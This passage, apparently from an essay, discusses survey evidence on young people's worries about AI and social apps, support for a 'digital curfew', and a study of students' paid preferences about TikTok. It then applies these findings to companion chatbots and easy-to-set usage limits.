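The closest available evidence suggests many young people worry about these technologies and would accept some limits. In a 2025 Pew survey, 58% of Americans under 30 thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over. In Britain, the standards body BSI surveyed 1,293 people aged 16 to 21 the same year, and half said they would support a "digital curfew" restricting some apps and sites after 10 p.m. But 42% had lied about their age online, so some supporters of a curfew might also get around it.

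Young adults can also choose to use a product that they would rather nobody around them used. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied American university students in 2023 and found that TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many apparently used TikTok because their friends did. Deleting a companion chatbot doesn't leave a student out of what her friends are doing, so she may use hers simply because she wants to. The provider could find out by asking her, and by making it as easy to set a limit as to start another conversation.
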